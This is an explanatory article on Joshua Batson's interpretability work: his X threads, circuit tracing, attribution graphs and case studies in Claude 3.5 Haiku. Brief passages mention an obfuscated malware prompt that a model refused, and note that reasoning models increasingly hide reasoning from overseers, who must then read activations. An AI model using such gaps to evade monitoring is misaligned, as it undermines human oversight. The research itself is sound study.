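# Joshua Batson on X: explaining what happens inside language models

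## Joshua Batson's X account and the threads on record

Joshua Batson is a mathematician and former computational biologist who now does interpretability research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, how a trained model produces its output. Batson is the last and corresponding author of "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", a long 2025 paper on the inner workings of one Claude model. He posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @thebasepoint, and his threads (series of linked posts) go back at least to 2019. More of the recorded threads are about biology than about language models.

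Batson has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT, according to *Inside the Mind of an AI Model*, an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem. He then worked on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, according to the host who introduced *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, his 2025 lecture to a Stanford class, which shares its title with the paper. The host also said that Batson led the "circuits effort" of Anthropic's interpretability team. A circuit is a group of parts inside a model that together carry out some computation. His name again comes last in the author list that Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives for the companion paper, "Circuit Tracing". He also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and many other researchers from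 Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Stanford lecture, Batson used a chatbot's greeting as an example. Given "how", the model predicts "can"; given "how can", it predicts "I"; then it predicts "assist" and "you". Each new token is added to the text, and the whole text goes through the model again. Explaining a model's answer therefore comes down to explaining how it produces the next token.

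That step starts by converting each token into its embedding, a fixed list of numbers. The embeddings pass through a neural network, a long series of multiplications and simple functions arranged in layers, which produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model outputs the token with the highest score, or sometimes a lower-scoring one, because developers usually add some randomness. In a transformer, the design nearly all current language models use, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream.

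A language model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which are the multipliers inside the network, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the values that the network's internal units take while it processes a text, so they change with every prompt. Anyone who has the model can print out all the weights and activations.

Batson calls one answer to "what is the model doing?" tautological: it turns words into numbers, multiplies them, applies simple functions and produces a word. That answer is true, but nobody can use it to work out what the model should or shouldn't be able to do. He wants to know what the model learned, how the model represents it, and how it shows up in behaviour. Studying single units, or neurons, sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to cars or to eyes, but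 it mostly fails in language models. Batson showed his Stanford audience a neuron that became active on computer code, some Chinese, some mathematics and a passage about hemlock and Socrates. Training rewards the network for predicting text, which doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning. Circuit tracing, his team's method, therefore works with patterns spread across many neurons.

The reasons for doing such research have changed since then. In December 2026 Batson's colleague Jack Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had moved from its old aim, a full understanding of how models work, to research useful for safety work now or within about 18 months. One of the motives Lindsey (2026) gave in *Interpretability team priorities update* is that newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. This means an overseer has to learn more from the activations.

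### The archive and its gaps

The only archive of @thebasepoint found so far is partial. It contains no thread on circuit tracing, though it could easily have missed one. It does contain threads on other subjects, including three from Batson's years in biology. Lindsey wrote the archived thread dated 27 March 2025, the day the programmer Simon Willison linked to Anthropic's two new papers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The sources for Batson's own explanations of circuit tracing are his talks and interviews.

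### Noisy cells and identical viruses

In October 2019 Batson posted a thread announcing a preprint on single-cell RNA sequencing, a technique that counts the messenger RNA molecules in individual cells to find out which genes each cell is using. The technique captures only a small fraction of these molecules. Batson's example in the thread was a cell with 500,000 molecules, of which the experiment captures 5,000, or 1%. At that rate, if a gene has 100 molecules in the cell, an average of one will be captured, and in more than a third of such cells none will be, so a zero in the data may mean either that the gene is silent or that the experiment missed it.

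Biologists have many algorithms for cleaning up such data, and each has a setting that controls how much it smooths. More smoothing removes more noise but can also erase real differences between cells. Researchers have to choose the setting without knowing the true contents of the cell. In *Molecular Cross-Validation for Single-Cell RNA-seq*, Batson, Royer and Webber (2019) proposed randomly splitting the molecules captured from each cell into two groups, so that each group acts as a separate, shallower measurement of the same cell. The researcher fits the cleaning algorithm on one group and checks how well its output predicts the other.

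The reason it works fits in one line. Call the two groups $x'$ and $x''$, put them on the same scale, and let $f$ be the cleaning algorithm. If the two groups are independent samples of the cell, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x') - x''\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x') - \mathbb{E}[x'']\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x'').$$

A researcher can measure the left side. The first term on the right is the error against the cell's true contents, which nobody can measure directly. The second is the noise in the held-out group, which is the same for every algorithm because no algorithm working from $x'$ can predict noise independent of $x'$. So the setting that minimises the measurable error also minimises the true error. With finite data, the match is close but not exact. The match also depends on sequencing methods that tag each molecule, since otherwise the counts do not represent independent captures.

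The naive check, which compares the cleaned data with the input, gives the wrong answer because the error is zero when the algorithm does nothing.

To test the idea, the three researchers needed cells whose contents they already knew, at least roughly. They took 4,581 neurons with at least 20,000 recorded molecules each and kept only 3,000 per cell, to imitate an ordinary shallow experiment. They used 90 per cent of these for fitting and held back 10 per cent for checking, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They tried three kinds of algorithm: principal component analysis, which keeps only the main directions of variation; diffusion, which averages each cell with its most similar neighbours; and a deep autoencoder, a neural network that passes the data through a narrow layer. For all three, the error on the 10 per cent held back and the error against the full counts were lowest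 at nearly the same settings. Diffusion with two steps had the lowest error overall by both measures. The full counts were themselves a sample, since a mammalian cell holds hundreds of thousands of molecules, but the team also ran the comparison on 4,096 simulated cells whose underlying distribution they knew.

The preprint's most telling example is MAGIC, a popular cleaning program that combines the first two approaches. Batson and colleagues ran it on cells changing from one type (epithelial) to another (mesenchymal). With its default settings of 100 components, 10 neighbours and 7 diffusion steps, MAGIC produced a very smooth transition, with one marker gene fading as another rose. Cross-validation selected 20 components, 4 neighbours and a single step. The trend was still there with these settings, but it was much more ragged, and cells late in the transition differed widely from one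 another. A biologist who already expected a smooth transition would have preferred the default result, and Batson and colleagues warn of "the danger of evaluating denoising methods by agreement with expected patterns". Interpretability researchers face a similar hazard, because they have no known correct answer to check their account of a model against, and the account may look tidy only because of the tool they used.

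In a June 2020 thread, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Batson uses a toy model to examine what can be inferred about transmission from identical virus genomes. A virus can pass through several people without mutating, so two patients can carry viruses with the same genetic sequence even if neither infected the other.

In an example with made-up numbers (not Batson's), each infected person infects two others, and the genome passes on unchanged 60 per cent of the time. The original genome then survives a chain of three infections about 22 per cent of the time. Each carrier of that genome passes it on unchanged to 1.2 new people on average, so the group of carriers grows to about 32 after ten rounds. Only 31 of the 496 possible pairs in that group are direct transmissions, so a pair picked at random has a one in sixteen chance of being one. That is far higher than the chance for two random patients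 in a city, but nowhere near proof. To say who infected whom, investigators still need to know who met whom and when.

Identical genomes are more useful in large numbers. Tran Kiem, Paredes and colleagues used pairs of identical sequences to study how the virus spread through a population in *Fine-scale patterns of SARS-CoV-2 spread from identical pathogen sequences* (2025). A pair may be several infections apart, but that matters little for this purpose as long as such pairs are more common between groups that infect each other more. Batson had no part in that study.

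A third thread from this period, posted in August 2021, is about the Lambda variant of the same virus. Scientists first identified the variant in Peru, and the World Health Organization had listed it as a variant of interest that June.

### mlux and the logit lens

The archived thread closest to Batson's present work dates from 31 December 2025. In it he presents mlux, a software library for studying open models on a Mac. Anyone can download an open model's weights and use them to record and change any activation, whereas users of a closed model such as Claude see only its output text. With mlux, people can try such experiments without renting data-centre machines.

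One of the simplest experiments of this kind is the logit lens. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each token in its vocabulary before it picks one. Normally the model computes them once, at the very end. It takes the residual stream after the last layer, $h_L$, rescales it with an operation called layer normalisation (LN), and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which turns internal numbers back into scores for tokens:

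$$\text{logits} = W_U \,\mathrm{LN}(h_L).$$

The logit lens applies the same final step to the residual stream after an earlier layer $\ell$, computing $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$. This gives a ranking of tokens, which can be read as the model's prediction if it stopped at that layer. For example, with the prompt "The opposite of hot is" and a 24-layer model, the lens might give nonsense at layer 4, a mix of temperature words at layer 12 and "cold" from layer 18 on. That would suggest that the model reaches its answer about three quarters of the way through.

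The logit lens takes little compute, since it needs no training and reuses the model's existing weights. But it assumes that early layers represent information in the same coordinates as the last layer, which is questionable. During training, only the final residual stream passes through the unembedding matrix, so earlier ones may not be readable through it. When the lens gives nonsense at layer 4, that layer may not yet contain a prediction, or it may contain one in a form the lens can't read. A later variant, the Jacobian lens, tries to correct for how representations change from one layer to the next.

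A lens can show the layer at which "cold" appears, but even a perfect one would not show which earlier parts of the model put it there. Batson's research at Anthropic focuses on tracing those causes.

### Commercial data and "all lawful use"

The latest of these threads, from 28 February 2026, is about commercially available data and "all lawful use" of AI rather than the insides of models. The phrase comes from a dispute between Batson's employer, Anthropic, and the US Department of Defense. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the Pentagon wanted to remove restrictions on its use of Claude and deploy it for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. As an Anthropic employee, Batson has a stake in the dispute.

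The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that Anthropic's restriction was unnecessary because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Whether that is reassuring depends on what counts as surveillance. Data brokers sell phone location records, among much else, and a government agency can buy them like any other customer. If buying and analysing such records is legal and does not count as mass surveillance, then a contract that allows every lawful use allows that too. Just Security objects that the official assurances rest on an unstated assumption about what counts as surveillance.

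The intelligence agencies' own advisers had warned about this years before. Meyer (2023), in *U.S. intelligence can snoop on Americans too easily*, reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had just declassified a January 2022 paper on how easily agencies can buy such data. Its advisers observed that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices. The Conversation quotes this passage in an article on the same loophole. People already carry phones that track them, and that data is for sale. Congress has passed no federal data privacy law to stop the trade, and AI systems can now learn from the databases that agencies build.

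The advisers' paper is less helpful on the legal point. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, considers it an important limitation that the advisers did not attempt "an independent legal analysis". They described what agencies can buy and recommended how to handle it, but they did not work out which uses of it the law permits, and the meaning of "all lawful use" depends on that.

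## How circuit tracing produces an attribution graph

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, outputs "Austin". A person would probably first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may go through the same two steps internally, or it may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. The output alone doesn't show which. Circuit tracing is an attempt to find out by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps behind one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and Batson and his co-authors applied it to the Dallas prompt in the companion "Biology" paper.

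### From neurons to features

Most neurons in a language model, like the one Batson showed at Stanford, respond to unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

To find the combinations of neurons that stand for single concepts, researchers assume that only a few concepts are in play on any one token. Batson described this assumption, which comes from neuroscience, as only a slightly better guess than hoping that single neurons make sense. His team recorded activations on a huge amount of text and searched for a "dictionary" of directions from which each recording could be rebuilt using only a few entries. The search minimises

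$$\sum_i \left( \|x_i - D a_i\|^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 \right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of activations recorded on the $i$-th token. The columns of $D$, all kept to a standard length, are the dictionary's directions, called features. The entries of $a_i$ give how strongly each feature is present on that token. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of the entries in $a_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

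According to Batson, the team spent a few months on sophisticated algorithms for this problem before finding that a simple one-layer network, a sparse autoencoder, worked better because it was easy to scale up. They used it to fit about 30 million features to the middle layer of an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One of his favourite features is active when the input is about the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to the bridge's name in English and other languages, to a photograph of it, and to a sentence about driving from San Francisco to Marin that doesn't mention the bridge.

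Batson still found the result unsatisfying. A feature like this shows that the bridge is represented at one point in the model, but not how earlier layers produced that representation or how later layers use it. Similarly, in the Dallas example, finding an active Texas feature would not show that the model used it to reach Austin, since the feature might have no effect on the answer.

### The replacement model

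In a transformer layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, uses neurons to process the information at each position. Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to take an MLP's input and produce the same output using sparse features. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation, so researchers can trace causes through it, whereas an autoencoder only describes the activations at one point. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and Ameisen and colleagues built on their procedure.

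The new element is that the transcoder is "cross-layer". Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

In the first equation, $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ gives each feature a score, and JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero. What remains is $a^{\ell}$, the feature activations. In the second equation, the decoder matrices $W_{\text{dec}}$ turn the features from layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers into $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, an estimate of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. Training minimises

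$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

This loss is again a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The function tanh levels off at 1, at a speed set by $c$, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. Multiplying by the size of a feature's decoder weights prevents training from lowering the penalty, without changing anything else, by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate.

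Batson gave two reasons for letting features skip layers. First, neighbouring layers in a deep model are almost interchangeable, so there is little reason to expect each unit of computation to sit in exactly one. Second, some computations are trivial, such as one word prompting the next, yet in a layer-by-layer account they pass through dozens of features. Ameisen and colleagues found an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may hide something real, because it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer in the longer one.

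The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model, using text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's about half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

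The replacement model agrees with the original half the time, which makes it unreliable for explaining any particular answer. So for each prompt the researchers build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, measure the gap $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer and token position, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also copy the original's layer normalisation scaling factors and its attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws from each other position, and hold them fixed. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

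### Drawing the Dallas graph

Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, which means that the effects can simply be added up. The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, W_{\text{enc},t},$$

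where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the two features' layers. For each layer $\ell$ in between, the formula takes what the source adds there, carries it forward to the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns (this is the matrix $J$), and measures how well it matches what the target's encoder responds to. A target's score before the threshold is the sum of its incoming links.

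Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature gets 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.3 from an error term, for a total score of 2.9. If its threshold is 2.5, it becomes active. It would stay inactive if either the Texas feature or the "say a capital" feature were missing.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is pruning. A feature may matter only through others, so the algorithm has to count indirect routes as well. Call $N$ the table of all link weights, with minus signs dropped and each node's incoming links scaled to add up to 1. Then $N^2$ covers routes of two links, $N^3$ routes of three, and the total influence of every node on every other is

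$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

By default the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links. The cut-off is a matter of judgement. For one prompt about an acronym, a stricter setting reduced the graph from the default's 55 nodes to 27, but the completeness score fell from 0.70 to 0.58. That score measures how much of the computation the graph accounts for.

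Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and group features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes". On the Dallas prompt, one Texas feature responds to the state's politics and courts and another to phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas". The researchers put both in the Texas group because the difference doesn't matter for this prompt. After grouping, the main route is easy to follow. Dallas features activate Texas features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the token "Austin".

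The graph also contains shortcuts. Texas features raise the score of "Austin" without going through "say Austin", and Dallas features have direct positive links to Austin features. Batson and his co-authors therefore conclude that real two-step reasoning takes place alongside shortcut reasoning.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. To test whether it also holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and observe the effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

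The swap is the more persuasive experiment. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which California features were active. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". The researchers sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly when they didn't represent a US state.

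During the Stanford lecture, someone on Zoom objected that the words in the example often appear together on the internet, so simple statistics might explain the answer and the graph might be overcomplicating things. Batson replied that Houston also appears with Dallas in the training data, yet the model doesn't answer "Houston", so it must be using "capital" as well. But he conceded that having "capital" and "Dallas" close together may be enough, since the ungrammatical prompt "the capital of Dallas is" also produces "Austin" and some links in the graph are weak. He later added that if the model relied only on which words follow which, it is unclear why researchers could swap the state and get the right capital.

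The Houston reply rules out only the simplest version of the objection, since a model could still have memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" together go with "Austin". The swap is stronger evidence because the prompt stays the same and only the internal representation of the state changes. It shows that later layers can take whichever state is represented and produce its capital. The swap doesn't measure how much of the ordinary answer comes by that route and how much by the shortcuts.

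Interventions are also a weaker check than they may seem, because the researchers hold attention fixed, which nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph. The real test is whether the later effects and the final output also match. Setting a feature to zero often did not change the output, so the researchers had to push it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They also tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. The local replacement model matched the original well one layer after a disturbance, but errors built up over later layers.

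### Where the method fails

The researchers chose the Dallas prompt as an example of success. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A trained user can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. When announcing the two papers, Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, while a model may write thousands of words when working through a hard problem.

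Some failures come from the error terms, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the graph cannot trace causes back past them. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt partly written in scrambled letters. The model refused, but the graph could not show why, because almost every node on the scrambled part was an error term.

Features can also be too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders split the concept into even narrower features. This is one reason researchers have to group features by hand. Graphs also show only active features, so they leave out suppressed features even when the answer depends on them.

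The largest gap is attention. Since the method copies the attention patterns, it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model supplies "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", which is true but explains very little. Similarly, when the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options and omits the step that picked out 1945. Asked at Stanford about leaving attention out, Batson called the choice "expedient" and said that it loses a lot. An MLP works on one position at a time, but a replacement for attention would have to handle every position at once, and the team was not sure how to design one.

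### Tracing attention

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Batson is one of the co-authors. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own pattern. A head scores how strongly one position should draw on another by multiplying the two positions' residual streams through a fixed matrix. If each stream is written as a sum of features, with directions $u_i$ and $v_j$ and activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, the score splits into contributions from pairs:

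$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j.$$

Here $x_q$ is the stream at the attending position, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix. The full formula also has bias and error terms. Researchers can rank the feature pairs by size to see which ones led the head to attend there. They also record how much each head contributes to each link in the graph.

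This explained both earlier failures, at least in outline. In the Aunt Sally text, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reversed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" within those heads, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested other typical names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed the letter the model chose.

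To track individual heads in this extension, Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the links may hold only for the exact prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other positions. The team later released HeadVis, described on its Transformer Circuits Thread site, to study what single heads do across many texts, because a head's behaviour on one narrow dataset can look quite different from its general behaviour.

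### Open tools and a replication

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and that a larger one for the 9B version would take about 3,800. Outsiders could therefore do much more with the method once ready-made transcoders were available. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia where anyone can generate a graph for their own prompt. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed the library and later described it with their mentors in a workshop paper, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025). It works on open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and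 users can change features as well as look at them.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 features, about 79 of them active per token, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 59 per cent of the time.

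The graph contained features for large numbers, and some unexpected ones for odd and even numbers, but they did not match the known neurons neatly. The neurons' effects shift with the starting year, as a comparison requires. The most influential feature, however, promoted numbers above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Goodfire built the graph from a single prompt, the one with 1711, which helps explain why it found a feature so specific to that range. The replication supports the claim that circuit tracing finds relevant parts of a mechanism, but it also suggests that a transcoder may divide the mechanism differently from the model's own neurons.

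### More than one circuit for one task

A circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that can perform a task alone, with every other connection set to zero. In their main task, the model has to name who receives something, so it should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After finding one set that worked, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but the model answered every example correctly with either set. Of all the connections used across twenty such sets, 0.15 per cent appeared in every set.

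Repeated searches without the penalty also gave sets with very little in common. Other established search methods gave different circuits when the researchers changed details that should not matter, such as the names in the sentence. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits as meaningful because each has a causal effect on the task, but they argue that researchers should stop treating any one of them as *the* mechanism.

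Their circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, not transcoder features, so the finding does not directly apply to the Dallas graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists as an open question whether circuits made of features are also non-unique. Chen and colleagues looked for any set of parts that could perform the task alone, while an attribution graph starts from what was active on a particular prompt. But the graph also depends on the researchers' choices, including which transcoder they trained and where they stopped pruning. Different choices might produce a different, equally convincing explanation.

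*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of city–state–capital question as the Dallas example using single neurons, and found small groups that encode the intermediate steps. Changing those groups changed the answer. This supports the two-step account without relying on a transcoder, and suggests that neurons are more usable as units than the case for features assumes. It does not show that the circuit is unique, however. The 2026 study also compared two standard ways of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

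## Three findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku and how Batson tells them

Early in the Stanford lecture, Batson listed three common statements about language models: they only match patterns from similar training examples, they use only shallow and simple heuristics, and they work one word at a time. He placed these somewhere between myths, outdated claims, and claims that are true on one philosophical reading but miss the point. He thought models combine abstract representations, run many computations in parallel and plan many tokens ahead.

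His main evidence came from the "Biology" paper, so it concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku and short prompts. The paper is more guarded than the lecture. Batson and his co-authors write that their results are "only claims about specific examples". They had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. When a listener at Stanford asked how carefully the team had selected its examples, Batson estimated that they can see some non-trivial part of what is happening in about 40 per cent of the prompts they try. The paper's figure of a quarter uses a stricter standard, counting only prompts for which the method gave satisfying insight.

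### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The researchers gave the model "The opposite of 'small' is", followed by an opening quotation mark so that the next token should be the answer. They did the same in French and Chinese. The model answered "large", "grand" and the Chinese word for "big". A model that only matched patterns might have learned these three word pairs separately. Batson described this possibility as a French Claude and a Chinese Claude inside Claude.

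The three graphs shared a core instead. Features for smallness and for antonyms, which respond to many languages, lead to features that promote words for "large". Other features track the language of the opening quotation mark, and the two groups together select the word. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. But only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the most important features differed more between languages than the active features did.

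The researchers then swapped one ingredient at a time in the original model:

| Swap | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym features for synonym features | "little" | "minuscule" | word for "tiny" |
| "Small" features for "hot" features | "cold" | "froid" | word for "cold" |
| Language features for those of another language | Chinese word for "big" | "big" | "grand" |

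The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts, yet they produced suitable French and Chinese words. That would be hard to explain if the model kept a separate word list for each language. The synonym swap required activations well above normal, though. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on an ordinary synonym prompt, and the answer changed at about four times in all three languages. For "hot", 1.5 times was enough.

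To find out how common shared features are, the team took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them, and measured the overlap

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active anywhere in the two versions. If each version activated 300 features and they had 100 in common, the overlap would be 100 out of 500, or 0.2 (these numbers are invented). The real overlap was low in the first and last layers, where the model handles the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than the team's 18-layer research model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. At Stanford, Batson said that this kind of generalisation increases with scale, but the comparison has only two models in it.

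In the lecture, Batson included the shared core and the swaps but left out the paper's finding that English is the default. The shared "say large" features often have stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Some earlier research by others found shared representations, and some found that models favour English. Batson and his co-authors conclude that both are partly true.

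Batson also told his audience that smallness combines with oppositeness to give largeness, but the graph can't show how this step happens. The antonym features seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the method leaves unexplained. The paper calls this a kind of "counterexample" that exposes a weakness of the method. The swaps show that the antonym features matter, but not how the model gets from "small" to "large".

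The finding is good but limited evidence against the first statement. It counts against the idea that the model looks up similar text, because a feature taken from an English prompt has the right effect in a Chinese one. But "small" and "large" must appear as opposites many times in the training data, and the model may well have memorised the pair. If so, it stored at least part of the memory in a form that works across languages. A student suggested a harder test using metaphors from one language that have no real translation in others. Batson said the team had not tried it.

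### Adding 36 and 59

For the second statement, Batson began by explaining why it helps to work in parallel. Adding 100 numbers one after another takes about 100 steps, and a model would need a layer for each. If it adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it needs only $\lceil \log_2 100 \rceil = 7$ rounds. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it makes sense for training to favour doing several things at once.

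His example was a much smaller sum, 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. To find out what each feature does when the model adds, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and marked on a grid which ones activated the feature. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers appears as a stripe, and a feature that responds to the total appears as a diagonal line. A third kind, which the team calls lookup table features, appears as separate points because it responds only to certain combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

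In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough to settle on 95.

There is a mathematical reason for the lookup table features. Since a feature's score simply adds up its inputs, two numbers that arrive separately give a score for $a + b$ of the form $s(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$, and therefore

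$$s(1,4) + s(2,3) = s(1,3) + s(2,4).$$

Suppose a feature is meant to be active whenever the total is 5. Both scores on the left must then be above the threshold, so at least one score on the right is too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So the model can't go from two separate numbers to a general "the sum is 5" feature in one step, and needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

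When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. The tens digit didn't change, which fits with a separate path for size. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although treating both numbers as ending in 6 would give 92. The experiments are better evidence for the two paths than for any exact account of how the model goes wrong.

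The 6-plus-9 feature is also active in text that has no plus sign, such as a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the citation was cut off after the first digit of the year, the model gave "995" a probability of 98.6 per cent. Suppressing the 6-plus-9 feature made "997" the most likely ending, at 54.8 per cent. Replacing it with a 9-plus-9 feature gave "998", at 66.6 per cent, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. The authors say they don't yet know how the model recognises that such a text requires addition.

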